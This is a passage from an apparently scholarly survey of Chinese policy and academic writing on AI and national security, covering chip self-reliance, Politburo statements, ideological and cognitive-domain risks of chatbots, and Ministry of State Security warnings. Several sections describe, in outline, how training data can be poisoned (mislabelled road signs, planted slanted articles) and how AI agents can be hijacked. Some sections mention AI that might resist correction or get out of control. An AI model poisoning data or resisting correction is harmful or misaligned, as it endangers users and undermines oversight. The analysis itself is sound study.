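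Wu and colleagues differ from the doctrinal authors mainly in where they begin. The doctrinal authors, working from the holistic concept, start with the fields of national security, put political security at the root, and ask how AI affects each field. Wu's group starts with the technology and asks where the fault lies. They treat national security as one of many areas in which to apply AI, listing it in the same table as traffic, disaster relief and workplace safety. Their governance discipline would still deal with "cognitive warfare" and threats to social stability, and its students would take a course on platform governance and content review, but they do not rank political danger above the other risks.

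They also name uncontrollable AI, which neither the 2020 outline nor the competition guides do. Among the threats to an intelligent system, they list the risk that it will evolve by itself and get out of control. They include "AI out of control" among the research topics for risk governance, and list threats to the survival of human civilisation under global cooperation. They conclude that the three disciplines must complement each other to keep AI from getting out of control in future.

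They never explain how a system would evolve beyond control, or what engineers would see beforehand. The phrase appears in long lists, one of which has "online public opinion out of control" as a separate item a few places later. The 2021 paper by Liu Yuqing and colleagues went much deeper into why tests can mislead. Wu's group acknowledge a related difficulty, that older methods of proving a machine safe assume its behaviour is fixed and fully checkable, which is not true of systems that learn from data. But their suggested courses don't address it. Students would learn to attack and test models, secure chips, audit algorithms and analyse manipulation, but no course covers a system that resists correction.

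## Dependence on foreign technology as an AI security risk, 2018 to 2026

China made national security studies and integrated circuits first-level disciplines at the same time. Chinese writing on AI often combines the two subjects by treating China's dependence on foreign chips as a security risk in its own right.

Training a large AI model takes thousands of advanced chips, which only a few firms in the world can design or make. It also takes a great deal of data and a software framework, and the two best-known frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, came from the American companies Meta and Google. Chinese scholars who see dependence on foreign suppliers as a security risk argue that a foreign government can order its companies to stop supplying these things, so a country that relies on them is vulnerable even while deliveries continue. They therefore treat making the technology at home as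 a security measure.

Withholding technology works best for chips. Chips already in a data centre keep running after a ban, but the owner cannot buy the next generation and falls further behind each time a foreign competitor upgrades. Software is harder to withhold because the main frameworks are open source and anyone can keep a copy. Chinese public figures disagree about whether the country has a shortage of data. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, told the journalists Ren Mingjie and Yang Jie (2024), in *360集团创始人周鸿祎*, that Chinese models still faced limits in both chips and data. Five months later, Xi called the country's data resources abundant.

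Even for chips, domestic production is only one possible remedy. A country can also stockpile chips, look for other suppliers or write software that needs less computing power. Chinese-made chips also do not reduce the endogenous risks that Fang Binxing described, since poisoned data will corrupt a model on any hardware.

### A Party handbook from April 2022

The Party applied this reasoning to technology in general before it applied it to AI. One detailed version is *Safeguard Technological Security* (2022), a section of a handbook on the holistic concept. Its named author is the Office of the Central National Security Commission, and Xi chairs the Commission. The original dates from 14 April 2022, six months before the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them in October 2022, so it was not a response to those restrictions. Emily Jin's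 English translation came out in January 2025, during the dispute over AI chips.

The Office counts technological backwardness among the root causes of China's defeats in modern times. It argues that no country can buy or beg for the most important technologies, because nobody who holds such an advantage will give it away, and that a state must own them to guarantee its economy and defence. It says China most urgently needs its own supply of oil and gas, raw materials, high-end chips, industrial software, crop seeds, scientific instruments and chemicals.

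AI appears later, in a list of frontier fields where China should seize the "commanding heights", alongside integrated circuits, quantum information and the deep sea. The Office does not mention that progress in AI depends on chips. In 2022 it still treated chips mainly as a technology China lacked, while presenting AI as a field in which China could take the lead.

The Office discusses risk in a few paragraphs at the end, under the heading on commanding heights. None of the section's six headings is about risk. The Office calls technology a double-edged sword that some people may use against the public, and it asks for faster legislation and an early-warning system covering AI, gene editing, self-driving cars, drones and service robots. It also mentions fairness and jobs.

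The Office uses the word "controllable" (可控) three times in the Chinese text. It says China should have independent and controllable core technologies, an independent and controllable supply of trained people, and controllable risks in research. It never uses the word to mean that a human can stop a machine.

The Office says China must pursue self-reliance without innovating behind closed doors, and that the harder others try to blockade it, the more it must avoid isolating itself. Jin's translation is gloomier than the original in one place. It says China's innovation capabilities begin "at a very weak starting point", while the Chinese says only that the country's capacity for original innovation is not yet strong.

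The Center for Strategic Translation, which published Jin's version, adds a glossary that gives some reason to doubt how closely state spending follows the security argument. The glossary cites economists who studied official lists of funded projects and found the money concentrated in sectors where Chinese firms already had an advantage or could soon gain one. If security were the only aim, more of the money would probably go to China's weakest sectors, though those may be the least able to use it.

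### What the chip controls changed

Worry about foreign suppliers predates both the 2022 controls and CAICT's 2018 paper. In a 2006 plan quoted in the glossary, the State Council said that real core technologies could not be bought. Officials at the time expected Chinese companies to learn by trading with the world. By 2016 the State Council was complaining that others controlled certain key technologies, and it wanted a national research base for high-end chips by 2020. From 2019, Washington restricted the telecoms company Huawei's access to American technology. The glossary's editors think American export controls confirmed the earlier fears.

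In October 2022 Washington began restricting chips specifically because of their use in AI, and Chinese authors increasingly treated the supply of chips as part of the AI problem. The Party handbook had listed high-end chips alongside crop seeds, but by 2024 TC260 counted export controls among AI's inherent risks. According to GZERO Media's *China worries about falling behind on AI*, researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading laboratory, told Premier Li Qiang in 2024 that China was far behind the United States and suffered from "a serious lack of self-sufficiency".

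It is hard to say how much of this change the controls caused, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after they took effect. ChatGPT alone would have made Chinese authors think harder about who leads in AI. *A Reshaped World?*, by Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong of Huaqiao University, starts from ChatGPT and argues that AI leadership will shape the distribution of power. The effects of the two events probably reinforced each other, since ChatGPT showed what advanced chips could do just as China was losing access to them.

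In his 2024 interview, Zhou said companies could keep building bigger models or adapt them to particular industries. Given the shortage, he thought specialised models suited China better.

### Falling behind as the greatest danger

A stronger version of the argument is that falling behind is itself the biggest security risk in AI. Political advisers came close to making this argument in March 2025, at the annual meetings of China's legislature and of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body whose members include scientists and businesspeople. Two months earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled leading American ones while using less computing power.

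Zhang Yunquan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a political adviser, described China's AI industry as besieged by a lack of computing power. Ma Jun and colleagues (2025) interviewed him for *四位全国政协委员畅谈2025科技新趋势* (roughly, "Four political advisers on technology trends in 2025"). Zhang compared a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips at Elon Musk's company xAI with the largest single Chinese centre on public record, which had about 10,000 chips. By his figures, the American cluster had about thirty times the computing power, although he called the gap two orders of magnitude, or a hundred times. He also said that the few Chinese centres able to train large models ran at no more than 30% efficiency, compared with 70 to 80% for American-type centres.

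Zhang thought DeepSeek showed both the value of clever algorithms and how short of hardware China was. He wanted the state to concentrate resources on leading companies and to build national clusters from Chinese chips. The state would approve new computing centres only if they passed a test of how well they could train or run large models.

In an interview for the same article, *'Using AI to secure AI' in large language model applications* (Global Times English edition, 2025), Zhou argued that large models sometimes hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods, because of the same ability to connect distant ideas that makes them useful. He therefore asked regulators to tolerate ordinary errors and let companies correct them before taking a product off the market. He said more companies could then emulate DeepSeek.

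Neither man ranked the dangers outright in these interviews, so one has to infer their ranking from what they asked for. Zhang wanted more computing power, and Zhou would accept more errors for faster progress. Zhou also listed serious risks. A model that has learned from a company's internal documents can leak them, and an attacker who takes over an AI agent connected to a factory could stop the production line. His remedy was to use AI models to guard other AI models. If he is right, a country with weak models will also have weak defences, which is perhaps the best reason to treat falling behind as a security problem. This view also suits Zhou's commercial interests, since he heads a company that sells cybersecurity. In Global Times' *AI development calls for 'AI+ security'* (2025), Qi Xiangdong, another adviser who runs a security firm, likewise called AI an arena of great-power competition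 and warned of data breaches and deepfake fraud.

Other delegates wanted stricter rules. China Daily's *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (2025) reports that a lawyer named Zhang praised AI as a driving force of industry but said hacked systems could endanger personal information, public order and national security. He wanted an AI security framework to be a priority. Zhou had sounded more cautious a year earlier, when OpenAI's video generator Sora had just shown how far ahead the Americans were. According to China Daily's *CPPCC member urges focus on AI security* (2024), he said China should pay more attention to security while it caught up.

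### The Politburo session of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first on the subject since October 2018. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave a lecture, and Xi Jinping then spoke. According to the state media account, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi told the leadership to "face disparities head-on" and win superiority in AI. He called for concentrated effort on high-end chips and foundational software, and for an "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) system in which Chinese hardware and software work together. Companies were to lead innovation, and the government was to support them through tax policy, procurement, finance, data and training.

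Xi discussed risk only after several paragraphs on development. He said that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and he called for laws, ethical rules, technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He wanted AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. In this short speech he used "controllable" to describe both China's command of its own supply chain and the behaviour of AI.

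Foreign specialists interpreted the session differently in DigiChina's forum *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute took the passage on chips as a direct response to American policy, and thought the leadership probably saw falling behind as an existential threat. That is his inference, since Xi mentions only disparities in the reported remarks. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, pointed out that the leadership had never before called AI risks "unprecedented", and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in such a document. They also noted that Xi described no specific danger, and wrote that the Politburo plausibly discussed extreme risks but that nothing confirms it.

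Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since 2018. The account of Xi's speech does not mention large language models, agents or artificial general intelligence. Chips are the only subject on which Xi named a specific weakness and a specific remedy. Scholars can therefore cite the session as a clear instruction on self-reliance, but on loss of control they can cite only the word "controllable".

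### Speed against caution

Some Chinese academics now list faster development among the measures that make AI safer. In *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* (roughly, "China's plan for global AI security governance and its practice"), Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan (2025), of Southwestern University of Finance and Economics, describe how China carries out this plan. They put accelerating China's own AI development first, followed by a governance framework, international cooperation and supplying security "public goods" to other countries.

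The doctrine does not specify how much delay officials should accept for a given risk. If a Chinese company found that its newest model behaved unpredictably in tests, caution would suggest holding the model back. But if falling behind is a security risk, the delay would harm security too.

Jie Dalei, a political scientist at Peking University, has acknowledged the general problem, though not with AI in mind. In *理论视野下的安全与发展* (roughly, "Security and development in theoretical perspective"), Jie distinguishes three possible relations between development and security, only one of which is the mutual reinforcement described in official slogans. He writes that managing the relationship is very challenging for China at its present stage.

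Authors who write about AI have offered several answers. Zhou proposes sorting errors by how much damage they do. He would be lenient about hallucination in general but regards it as very serious in medicine, law and finance, where he wants systems to check a model's output against specialist databases. This approach can work for mistakes that a user can notice and a company can correct, but it doesn't help with a system that resists correction.

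Yao Xu of Fudan University writes in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (2025) that China's objective is to seize the opportunities of rapid progress while guarding against the risks of unchecked development. A regulator would not learn from this which aim comes first when the two conflict.

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, argues that safety should be the top priority in developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He makes this argument in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with a commentator from the Party's newspaper, People's Daily. The headline ends "Better slow than sorry". His argument concerns superintelligence, so a ministry could accept it and still subsidise chips and spread existing AI through industry.

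Kristy Loke, an independent researcher who contributed to the DigiChina forum, thinks Chinese leaders see the contest with the United States as one they can win by putting AI to use, rather than as a race to AGI. If she is right, the conflict is smaller than it looks, because a country can slow frontier development without falling behind in how its factories and hospitals use AI. Zhang's demand for a world-leading foundation model and Xi's call for superiority are evidence against her view.

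Other scholars question the idea of a two-sided race. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly, "Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, criticise comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. They argue that viewing Chinese and American AI through the Cold War oversimplifies the international situation and overlooks everyone else involved. They do not deny the competition, but they want an accurate account of it as the basis for cooperation on safety. Fu Ying (2025), a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, blames politics for the lack of such cooperation. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, she complains that some countries are trying to shut down collaborative platforms just when the world needs them.

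### Chips and the 15th Five-Year Plan

Chen Xiangyang of CICIR analysed the approach to security in China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) in a journal article, summarised in English as *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan*. Chen says the United States is waging tariff, technology and resource wars against China. He also says China is moving from follower to frontrunner in AI, which he counts among ten new security domains. This makes it harder to argue that falling behind in AI threatens China's security, because a frontrunner has less reason to treat every delay as a danger.

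According to the summary, Chen also says the plan gives such prominence to the joint planning of development and security to correct officials' long-standing tendency to put development first. This account is at odds with the slogan about two wings of one body, which implies that officials need not choose between development and security.

The debate over chips has also become more specific. In March 2026 Zhou argued that chip policy should stop chasing only Nvidia's most advanced training chips, United Daily News (2026) reported in *勿盲目追求對標輝達晶片* (roughly, "Don't blindly chase Nvidia's chips"). Developers use training chips to build a model, and inference chips run the finished model whenever someone uses it. Zhou expected demand for inference to grow without limit as companies adopted AI agents, and said most companies could never afford Nvidia's B200. The Hong Kong news agency etnet (2026)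 reported in *【兩會焦點】周鴻禕* that he wanted Chinese inference chips so that the whole supply chain would be independent and controllable.

This makes self-reliance easier, since China may be able to make good inference chips sooner than it can match the best training chips. It would still leave China dependent on foreign technology to build the most capable models, and it would put many more agents to work. Zhou talked of tens of billions of them in industry.

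By July 2026 Zhou Hongyi was also using "controllable" for AI agents. At the World AI Conference he called them a "new species" that can carry out tasks by itself, according to 东方财富网's *周鸿祎出席WAIC 2026* (2026). He said AI must stay safe, trustworthy, reliable and controllable, and that the whole world now had to work out how to avoid misusing it or losing control of it.

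## Generative AI, ideology and the cognitive domain, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it gained more than 100 million users in under two months, according to Chen Yongwei's *超越 ChatGPT* (roughly, "Beyond ChatGPT", 2023). After chip shortages had led Chinese scholars to ask who could build AI, ChatGPT made them consider whose opinions people absorb when a machine answers their questions fluently. Specialists in international relations, law and journalism wrote about it, as did the schools of Marxism at Chinese universities. By November 2023, Cai Chiyu, Hu Yuxuan and Liu Zhi (2023), from the State Information Center and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, were analysing the risks of an "AI mode of production" from the standpoint of the holistic national security concept.

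Chen Yongwei lists the problems of generative AI as unemployment, inequality, monopoly, intellectual property, safety and privacy, ethics, and energy use, with no separate item for politics. Security scholars add ideology because national security doctrine puts political security first and they count official ideology as part of political security.

### Algorithms as gatekeepers

Much of their argument predates ChatGPT. Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan, of the China University of Mining and Technology, published *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理* (roughly, "How AI affects political security, and how to govern the risks") in December 2022. They discuss recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and automated social media accounts, but not chatbots. They fear that AI will cause conflicts over who controls national networks, estrange people from official ideology and weaken their support for the political system.

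Technical embedding (技术嵌入) concerns the technology's strengths and faults. Countries with better AI are tempted to intrude on other countries' networks and may obstruct countries that start to catch up. Officials who use AI to make decisions can go wrong because the data are biased, incomplete or tampered with, or because of overfitting, where a model matches its training data so closely that it handles new cases badly. The resulting bad policy can set off rumours and disorder.

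Failed gatekeeping (把关失灵) concerns who chooses what the public sees, and it can happen without any foreign enemy. Professional editors used to make this choice, but they now share the job with software and the people who write it. Zhang and Xu think that engineers build their own prejudices into the software and that companies put profit first, while the public cannot inspect the code. The software gives people more of what they click on, often violent or sexual material, and they stop seeing serious political views.

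Structural embedding (结构嵌入) concerns how AI and political institutions change each other. People give up privacy for convenience, and companies use the data to profile them. Those labeled low-value users then have less chance to take part in politics. If the government relies on a system that nobody can explain, it loses public trust when the system is wrong. Platforms also avoid sensitive political subjects and sell prominent positions in their rankings, so users turn their attention to entertainment and become politically apathetic.

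The pair mention the difficulty of controlling AI, citing the British philosopher David Collingridge, who observed that by the time people discover a technology's harmful effects, it is often too much a part of society to control easily. They think AI in politics is still a long way from that point. Their concern here is whether a society can control the spread of a technology, not whether a machine might resist its operators.

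Their remedies include auditing algorithms, penalizing platforms and teaching the public how AI works. They advise officials to respond to deepfakes by exposing falsehoods quickly, because people tend to hold on to the first account they hear. They say officials should then point out double standards in hostile reporting and compete to shape how the public explains events.

### Huang and Yao on ChatGPT

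In *A Reshaped World?* (June 2023), Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong apply these worries to chatbots. They divide power into technical power, institutional power (influence over international rules and standards) and discursive power (话语性权力, influence over what people say and believe). They think a country needs all three to protect its interests.

Huang and Yao argue that ChatGPT turns technical power into discursive power, which is held by whoever chooses a model's training material and the kinds of answer it tends to give. A broadcaster with a political message has to persuade an audience that knows who is speaking, whereas a chatbot's message reaches users as help with their own questions. Huang and Yao therefore conclude that this way of spreading ideology is harder to detect than earlier ones.

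They also rank the fields of national security by how closely AI is tied to them. Political, economic and military security are at the centre, where AI creates new issues. In network, nuclear and homeland security, AI mainly strengthens existing activities, and the other fields are more loosely connected. They then describe six groups of risk:

- **Public opinion.** Governments with advanced AI can mass-produce slanted text and fake video, and spread it through automated accounts. Deepfakes make people doubt genuine recordings too, which weakens the authority of governments and news media. Models also amplify prejudices in their training data.
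- **Data and ideological infiltration.** Officials may feed secrets into a model, and users reveal their identity and interests in conversation. A foreign state could combine scattered data on ports and shipments to detect preparations for war. It could also use profiles of particular groups, or of political leaders, to aim propaganda at them.
- **Unequal power.** Leading countries pull further ahead, and poorer ones lose the advantage of cheap labour. Within countries, technology companies take over some functions of the state and may "hijack" its power.
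- **War.** Generative AI can help identify targets, advise commanders and manage supplies. It can also produce fake witnesses and victims to turn an enemy's population against the fighting.
- **Law and crime.** Nobody is clearly responsible when a model's answer causes harm. Companies collect personal data without consent, and criminals with little skill can write malicious code or more convincing frauds.
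- **Jobs.** Generative AI threatens office work as well as manual work, and may cause a wave of unemployment that nobody can predict.

Huang and Yao do not include autonomous or uncontrolled AI among the risks. They say that ChatGPT lets people see "the dawn" of artificial general intelligence, and they list autonomy among its features, but they do not ask what an autonomous system might do against its owner's wishes. They call ChatGPT's working mechanism a "black box", but the danger they see in this is that it might store and pass on data. They expect generative AI to become the "core brain" of other technologies, but conclude only that people will lose jobs. They praise the speed and judgement of command systems run by generative AI and do not mention the chance of a serious mistake. Their policy section calls network technology neutral in itself, so danger has to come from the people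 who own or use it.

They give priority to catching up. They want a national AI development committee to end overlapping authority, tax incentives for basic research, and shared databases and computing power for companies. They claim that China is short of nearly 30 million people in the field, which is hard to believe for a research specialism. They also urge the government to break down ideological constraints when it recruits abroad, which is surprising given how much they worry about ideology in the rest of the article.

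These scholars want China to share models with developing countries, gain influence over international standards and weaken American technology alliances. One proposal is a cooperation organisation whose members would pool social data from several countries to train large models. They say the data must stay secure, but the pool would also be a rich source of data for the kind of national profiling they warn about.

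Within China, they recommend that companies report their training data to the government and that officials regularly inspect what models produce. The inspection results would affect a company's credit rating and tax treatment. They also want the law to divide responsibility among designers, users and maintainers. These measures suit the risks they list because each measure assumes that a person or company caused the harm.

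### How a chatbot is supposed to change minds

Scholars who worry about ideology mostly share one account of how a model influences people. Developers train the model on large quantities of internet text, which contains prejudices that they cannot fully remove. Huang and Yao add that a state with a dominant position in international data could plant malicious material. Developers then adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers, so the raters' preferences shape it as well.

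A student might ask a chatbot why a war began and be given one government's explanation as fact. The answer is polite and relevant, and it has no newspaper title or author's name to make the student suspicious. The student may never compare it with another account. If millions of people ask similar questions, a slant in the training data could become a common opinion without anyone having issued propaganda.

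A Chinese journal article, *ChatGPT等生成式人工智能诱发意识形态风险的机制、逻辑与治理* (roughly, "Mechanism, logic and governance of the ideological risks of ChatGPT"), argues that the risk originates in data, that algorithms make it worse, and that the model spreads it. The article also blames the pursuit of profit, which it says produces "digital colonialism" and an excess of entertainment. Chinese and foreign experts described a related danger in a report issued at the World Internet Conference in November 2023. According to Liu Yang and Li Xuanmin (2023), writing for Huanqiu, the experts warned that training data give models a bias in values and that capable tools make people dependent in their thinking. Dependence adds to the risk because a person who has stopped checking answers will not notice the bias.

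Scholars disagree about what chatbots do to "information cocoons" (信息茧房), in which people see only material that fits their existing tastes. Liu Haijun and Zhao Mengyi (2024), in *ChatGPT的意识形态风险及应对策略* (roughly, "The ideological risks of ChatGPT and how to respond"), list three risks, which are cocoons, technological monopoly and opaque algorithms. They think cocoons weaken official ideology's power to guide the public. Kong Dechen and Hou Yong (2024), of Jiangnan University's school of Marxism, argue that the way generative AI distributes information helps break cocoons open. Either could be right, depending on whether people use chatbots to confirm what they think or to ask about unfamiliar things, which researchers could study.

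Kong and Hou are also more hopeful in general. They think the state can use generative AI to make its own ideological work deeper and more precise, an idea also found in an essay in the Party School's newspaper. They list risks too, including biased algorithms, leaked private data and manipulated opinion. The more alarmed authors rarely discuss the implication that, if a model can pass on its makers' values unnoticed, a Chinese model can do so as well. Authors who call this infiltration by American models tend to describe it as guidance when the model is Chinese.

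Legal scholars treat the problem differently, because they need an act or a party to regulate. In July 2023 the government issued interim measures for generative AI services offered to the public in China, and lawyers began to comment on them. Song Yanmin (2026), of the People's Public Security University, examines data that crosses borders when people use generative AI. Song sees risks to national security, digital sovereignty, personal information and the AI industry itself, and so recommends both tighter domestic rules and international recognition of each country's data security standards. Legal scholars are therefore concerned about the data that leaves China through foreign models as well as the content those models produce.

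One 2023 article in a law journal goes beyond ideology and data. *论生成式人工智能的法律风险与治理路径* (roughly, "The legal risks of generative AI and how to govern them") lists the risk that algorithms may get out of control because of "emergence" (涌现), the appearance of abilities that developers did not plan. It recommends borrowing from "constitutional AI", a method in which developers train a model to follow a written set of principles. Scholars writing about ChatGPT in 2023 could therefore have discussed AI getting out of control, but Huang and Yao's survey of national security left it out.

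### From ideological security to the cognitive domain

"Ideological security" is a domestic idea. Zhang and Xu define it as a condition in which a country's dominant values are stable, accepted by most people and able to withstand outside ideas. A government can lose it through foreign propaganda, but also through dull textbooks or too many celebrity videos. Wang Jin (2023), an editor at the Party newspaper Guangming Daily, quotes the official demand that the Party keep leadership, management and "discourse power" in ideological work. Wang's remedies include domestic measures such as better teaching and a change in the distribution of state-owned industry.

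Writers who use the term "cognitive domain" (认知域) treat people's perceptions and beliefs as a place where states fight, alongside the physical domain of troops and equipment and the information domain of data and communications. They therefore look for an attacker, a target and a defence. The targets can include soldiers and political leaders as well as the public, and an attack can succeed by confusing them without converting them to any ideology.

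Huang and Yao introduce the military sense of the cognitive domain through NATO doctrine, which they say holds that victory depends more on capturing psychological and cultural high ground than on capturing territory. They then describe how an army could train generative AI to pose as battlefield survivors, talk with the enemy's citizens for long periods and spread opposition to the war. Zhang and Xu write that experts in psychological and cognitive warfare exploit people's tendency to choose information that suits them. Both pairs are civilians who borrow a military concept to describe what AI might do to public opinion.

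Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2025), of China Foreign Affairs University and Peking University, put cognitive warfare at the centre of *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* (roughly, "The impact of generative AI on international security"). They distinguish two effects of generative AI. It makes existing methods work better by letting states and other actors produce far more material at low cost. It also removes the limits of human writers, so messages can change quickly and pollute the information environment for a long time. For example, a model can keep rewriting a rumour for each audience and leave thousands of versions online, while a propaganda office with fifty writers can try only a few. Jia and Wang conclude that this will inevitably deepen division between states and raise the risk of conflict.

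Their argument does not depend on China being the victim, because the technology helps every side. Huang and Yao make a similar point about mistrust. They expect governments to blame domestic disputes on foreign AI, whether or not a foreign state is responsible, and they think this will damage relations further. This risk is a good reason to be careful with the term "cognitive domain", because an official who treats public anger as the result of an attack will look for the attacker and may overlook the grievance.

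Xiao Xi of Jilin University focuses more on public opinion. In Lau's summary, Xiao regards opinion as an arena of ideological force, warns that AI-made propaganda may polarise it, and says that AI blurs the boundaries between information, cognitive and physical warfare. The only thing the summary describes as beyond state control is a group of transnational technology companies. Xiao recommends strengthening technology, widening AI literacy and guiding citizens towards a "correct" understanding of AI's effects on society.

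By 2024 the cognitive domain had become an ordinary category in civilian regulation. TC260's first framework listed cognitive warfare and information cocoons under it. Feng Shuai and Xue Shikun (2025), of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, still prefer the older term "political security". In *人工智能与政治安全形态演变* (roughly, "AI and the changing form of political security") they argue that AI is changing the security of political power, institutions and values together. They therefore treat beliefs as part of political security, but not as a battlefield.

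### What the authors can prove

Few of these claims rest on a measured effect. Huang and Yao's figures for the effects of generative AI are about jobs, such as an OpenAI forecast that about 80% of American workers would see some of their tasks affected. On ideology, they mention users who found that ChatGPT played down the contributions of black women. This is evidence that a model's output can be biased, but not that reading it changed anyone's mind.

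Zhang and Xu's data do not support their conclusions. They cite a 2018 survey by the American company Unisys in which nearly 19% of Americans said they might not vote because outsiders could interfere with the voting system. From this they infer that AI can change people's political views through the media, although the survey asked about election interference. They also describe 30 deepfake videos that Reuters found during the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan. By their own account, most of these were scenes from 2017 relabelled as current. A person can do that with a false caption and no AI, and Zhang and Xu do not measure how much the videos raised tension.

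Experiments outside China support the general mechanism better than the Chinese authors do. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short text on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favoured one side. Those participants' texts and later survey answers leaned towards that side, and many did not notice the assistant's bias. This is close to what Huang and Yao describe, although the participants' opinions may have shifted because they had just argued for that side.

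In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues report a much larger test in Britain, in which nearly 77,000 people talked with 19 models about political issues. Training a model further to persuade, or telling it how to argue, made it considerably more persuasive, whereas tailoring its messages to each person added little. The result supports Huang and Yao's claim that whoever decides how a model is trained gains influence, but it counts against their fear that detailed profiles of groups and leaders will make propaganda much more effective.

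Neither experiment tested the claim that matters most to Chinese security scholars, that a foreign model can weaken loyalty to the political system. Changing an opinion on one issue during a conversation is much easier. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so ordinary users there have less contact with it than the literature suggests. Foreign text in the training data of Chinese models is a more likely channel of influence, but developers filter those models' answers on political subjects. A fair test would have Chinese users discuss the same questions with models trained on different material and measure their views again some weeks later.

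Chinese researchers have mostly studied questions other than how generative AI affects its users. In a 2026 review, Guo Jianan divides Chinese research on the content risks of generative AI into studies that identify risks and studies that propose ways to govern them. Ideology is now a standard item in lists of these risks, but neither kind of study needs to measure how the content affects users. The incident cards that Jia Kun and colleagues designed in 2025 use real cases, but they grade how serious an incident is and do not test whether it changed opinions.

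Li Zewei, Qi Jiayin and Fang Binxing (2025) come closer to a usable measure in *生成式人工智能系统的安全风险评估框架构建研究* (roughly, "A framework for assessing the safety risks of generative AI systems"). They borrow a method from ecology for identifying a source of stress, how far a population is exposed to it, and the effect, and they treat generative AI as the source of stress. Their preliminary indicators include how faithful a model's answers are, how widely the technology has spread and how readily users believe it. Scholars who write about ideology take that belief for granted. So far the team has tried the framework only on AI that assists doctors, where people can check answers against the patient's condition. Political answers are harder to score because researchers would first have to agree on what counts as faithful.

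## CICIR and the Ministry of State Security on AI, 2023 to 2026

On 16 November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared, the Ministry of State Security published an article about AI on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, where it had opened an account that summer. *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin, translates the article's title as "How to Resolve the National Security Challenges Brought by Artificial Intelligence". The ministry thought AI was very likely to change China's security landscape profoundly in the near future.

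The article came out one day after Xi Jinping met President Joe Biden in San Francisco, where, according to the Chinese statement, the two governments pledged to cooperate on governing AI. In 2024 CICIR, the think tank that foreign sources connect with the ministry, published something closer to a theory.

### The ministry's five risks

The Ministry of State Security named five kinds of risk from AI, according to Global Times' *Chinese authority warns AI may greatly alter national security landscape* (2023). South China Morning Post's *China’s spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology* (2023) adds detail on most of them.

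- Data theft: models learn from huge amounts of data, some of it sensitive, and a leak could seriously harm both personal privacy and national security.
- Cyberattack: AI makes it easy for hackers to launch targeted and well-hidden attacks.
- Economic harm: AI may replace human workers, and somebody could use it to manipulate information and cause panic in the financial markets.
- Data poisoning: attackers can disrupt a model by corrupting its training data.
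- Military harm: armies can build AI into lethal autonomous weapons, and can use it to link networks, commanders and operators so that strikes become more precise and reach further.

The ministry gave two examples of data poisoning. Corrupted data could make an intelligent car cause an accident, and it could let propaganda slip "negative thoughts" into public opinion. In both cases, someone tampers with the training data, perhaps by mislabeling pictures of road signs before a carmaker trains on them, or by planting slanted articles where a chatbot's developers will collect them. The ministry thus treated an ideological danger as a form of data poisoning, whereas Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, writing five months earlier, had made ideological infiltration a separate risk. The ministry also warned that replacing workers with AI could affect economic security, then social security and "even political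 security".

The passage on weapons is about the difficulty of assigning blame, since a weapon that recognises its own target and takes commands from far away can hide where an attack came from. Foreign critics of such weapons more often worry that the machine will choose the wrong target. The ministry's other military point is that AI makes strikes more accurate. This helps any army that has the technology, so it endangers China only when a foreign army has it.

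All of these risks except unemployment begin with a person who wants to do harm or gain an advantage. Neither newspaper report mentions an AI system acting against its operators, although Chinese computer scientists had published a detailed paper on this possibility two years earlier.

The Ministry of State Security called for clearer laws on privacy and data, a crackdown on crime involving AI, more alert companies and citizens, and exchanges of information and technology with other countries. It also told officials to respond prudently to the risks while seizing the initiative in developing AI, the doctrine's usual pairing of development and security. The reports don't mention the model testing that CAICT had asked for in 2018, perhaps because readers of the ministry's WeChat account can watch out for fraud but can't test models.

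The minister, Chen Yixin, is more openly political when he writes under his own name. In Lau's summary of his views in 2025, Chen says AI is restructuring power, social governance and civilisation. He wants China to speed up development while securing the political field, protecting its ideology and curbing extremism.

### Li Yan's two steps

*Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Li, 2024) sets out to explain why these risks belong to national security and what a state must be able to do about them. Li Yan works at CICIR's institute for technology and cyber security. Her five-page article appeared in an engineering journal on smart connected devices, published by a research institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group.

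Li calls one step the "sense of security" (安全感), a phrase that ordinarily means feeling safe. Li uses it to mean an understanding of why AI is a national security matter and how it affects the country's security. At this stage, a researcher traces the connections between the technology, its uses and the security of the state.

Li uses "securitization" (安全化) for the practical step, in which a state works out how to protect national security effectively in AI. She stresses the design and control of this process and says it should end in capacity, meaning the ability to act in a particular field.

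The ministry's example of a car trained on poisoned data shows how the steps would fit together. To acquire a "sense of security", officials would establish that carmakers train on data from outsiders, that a saboteur could alter the data, and that a wave of crashes would be a matter of public security. To "securitize" the problem, they would decide who checks the data, who can order the cars off the road, and how fast the order must reach the manufacturer. They would then have to find out whether those people can carry out these tasks.

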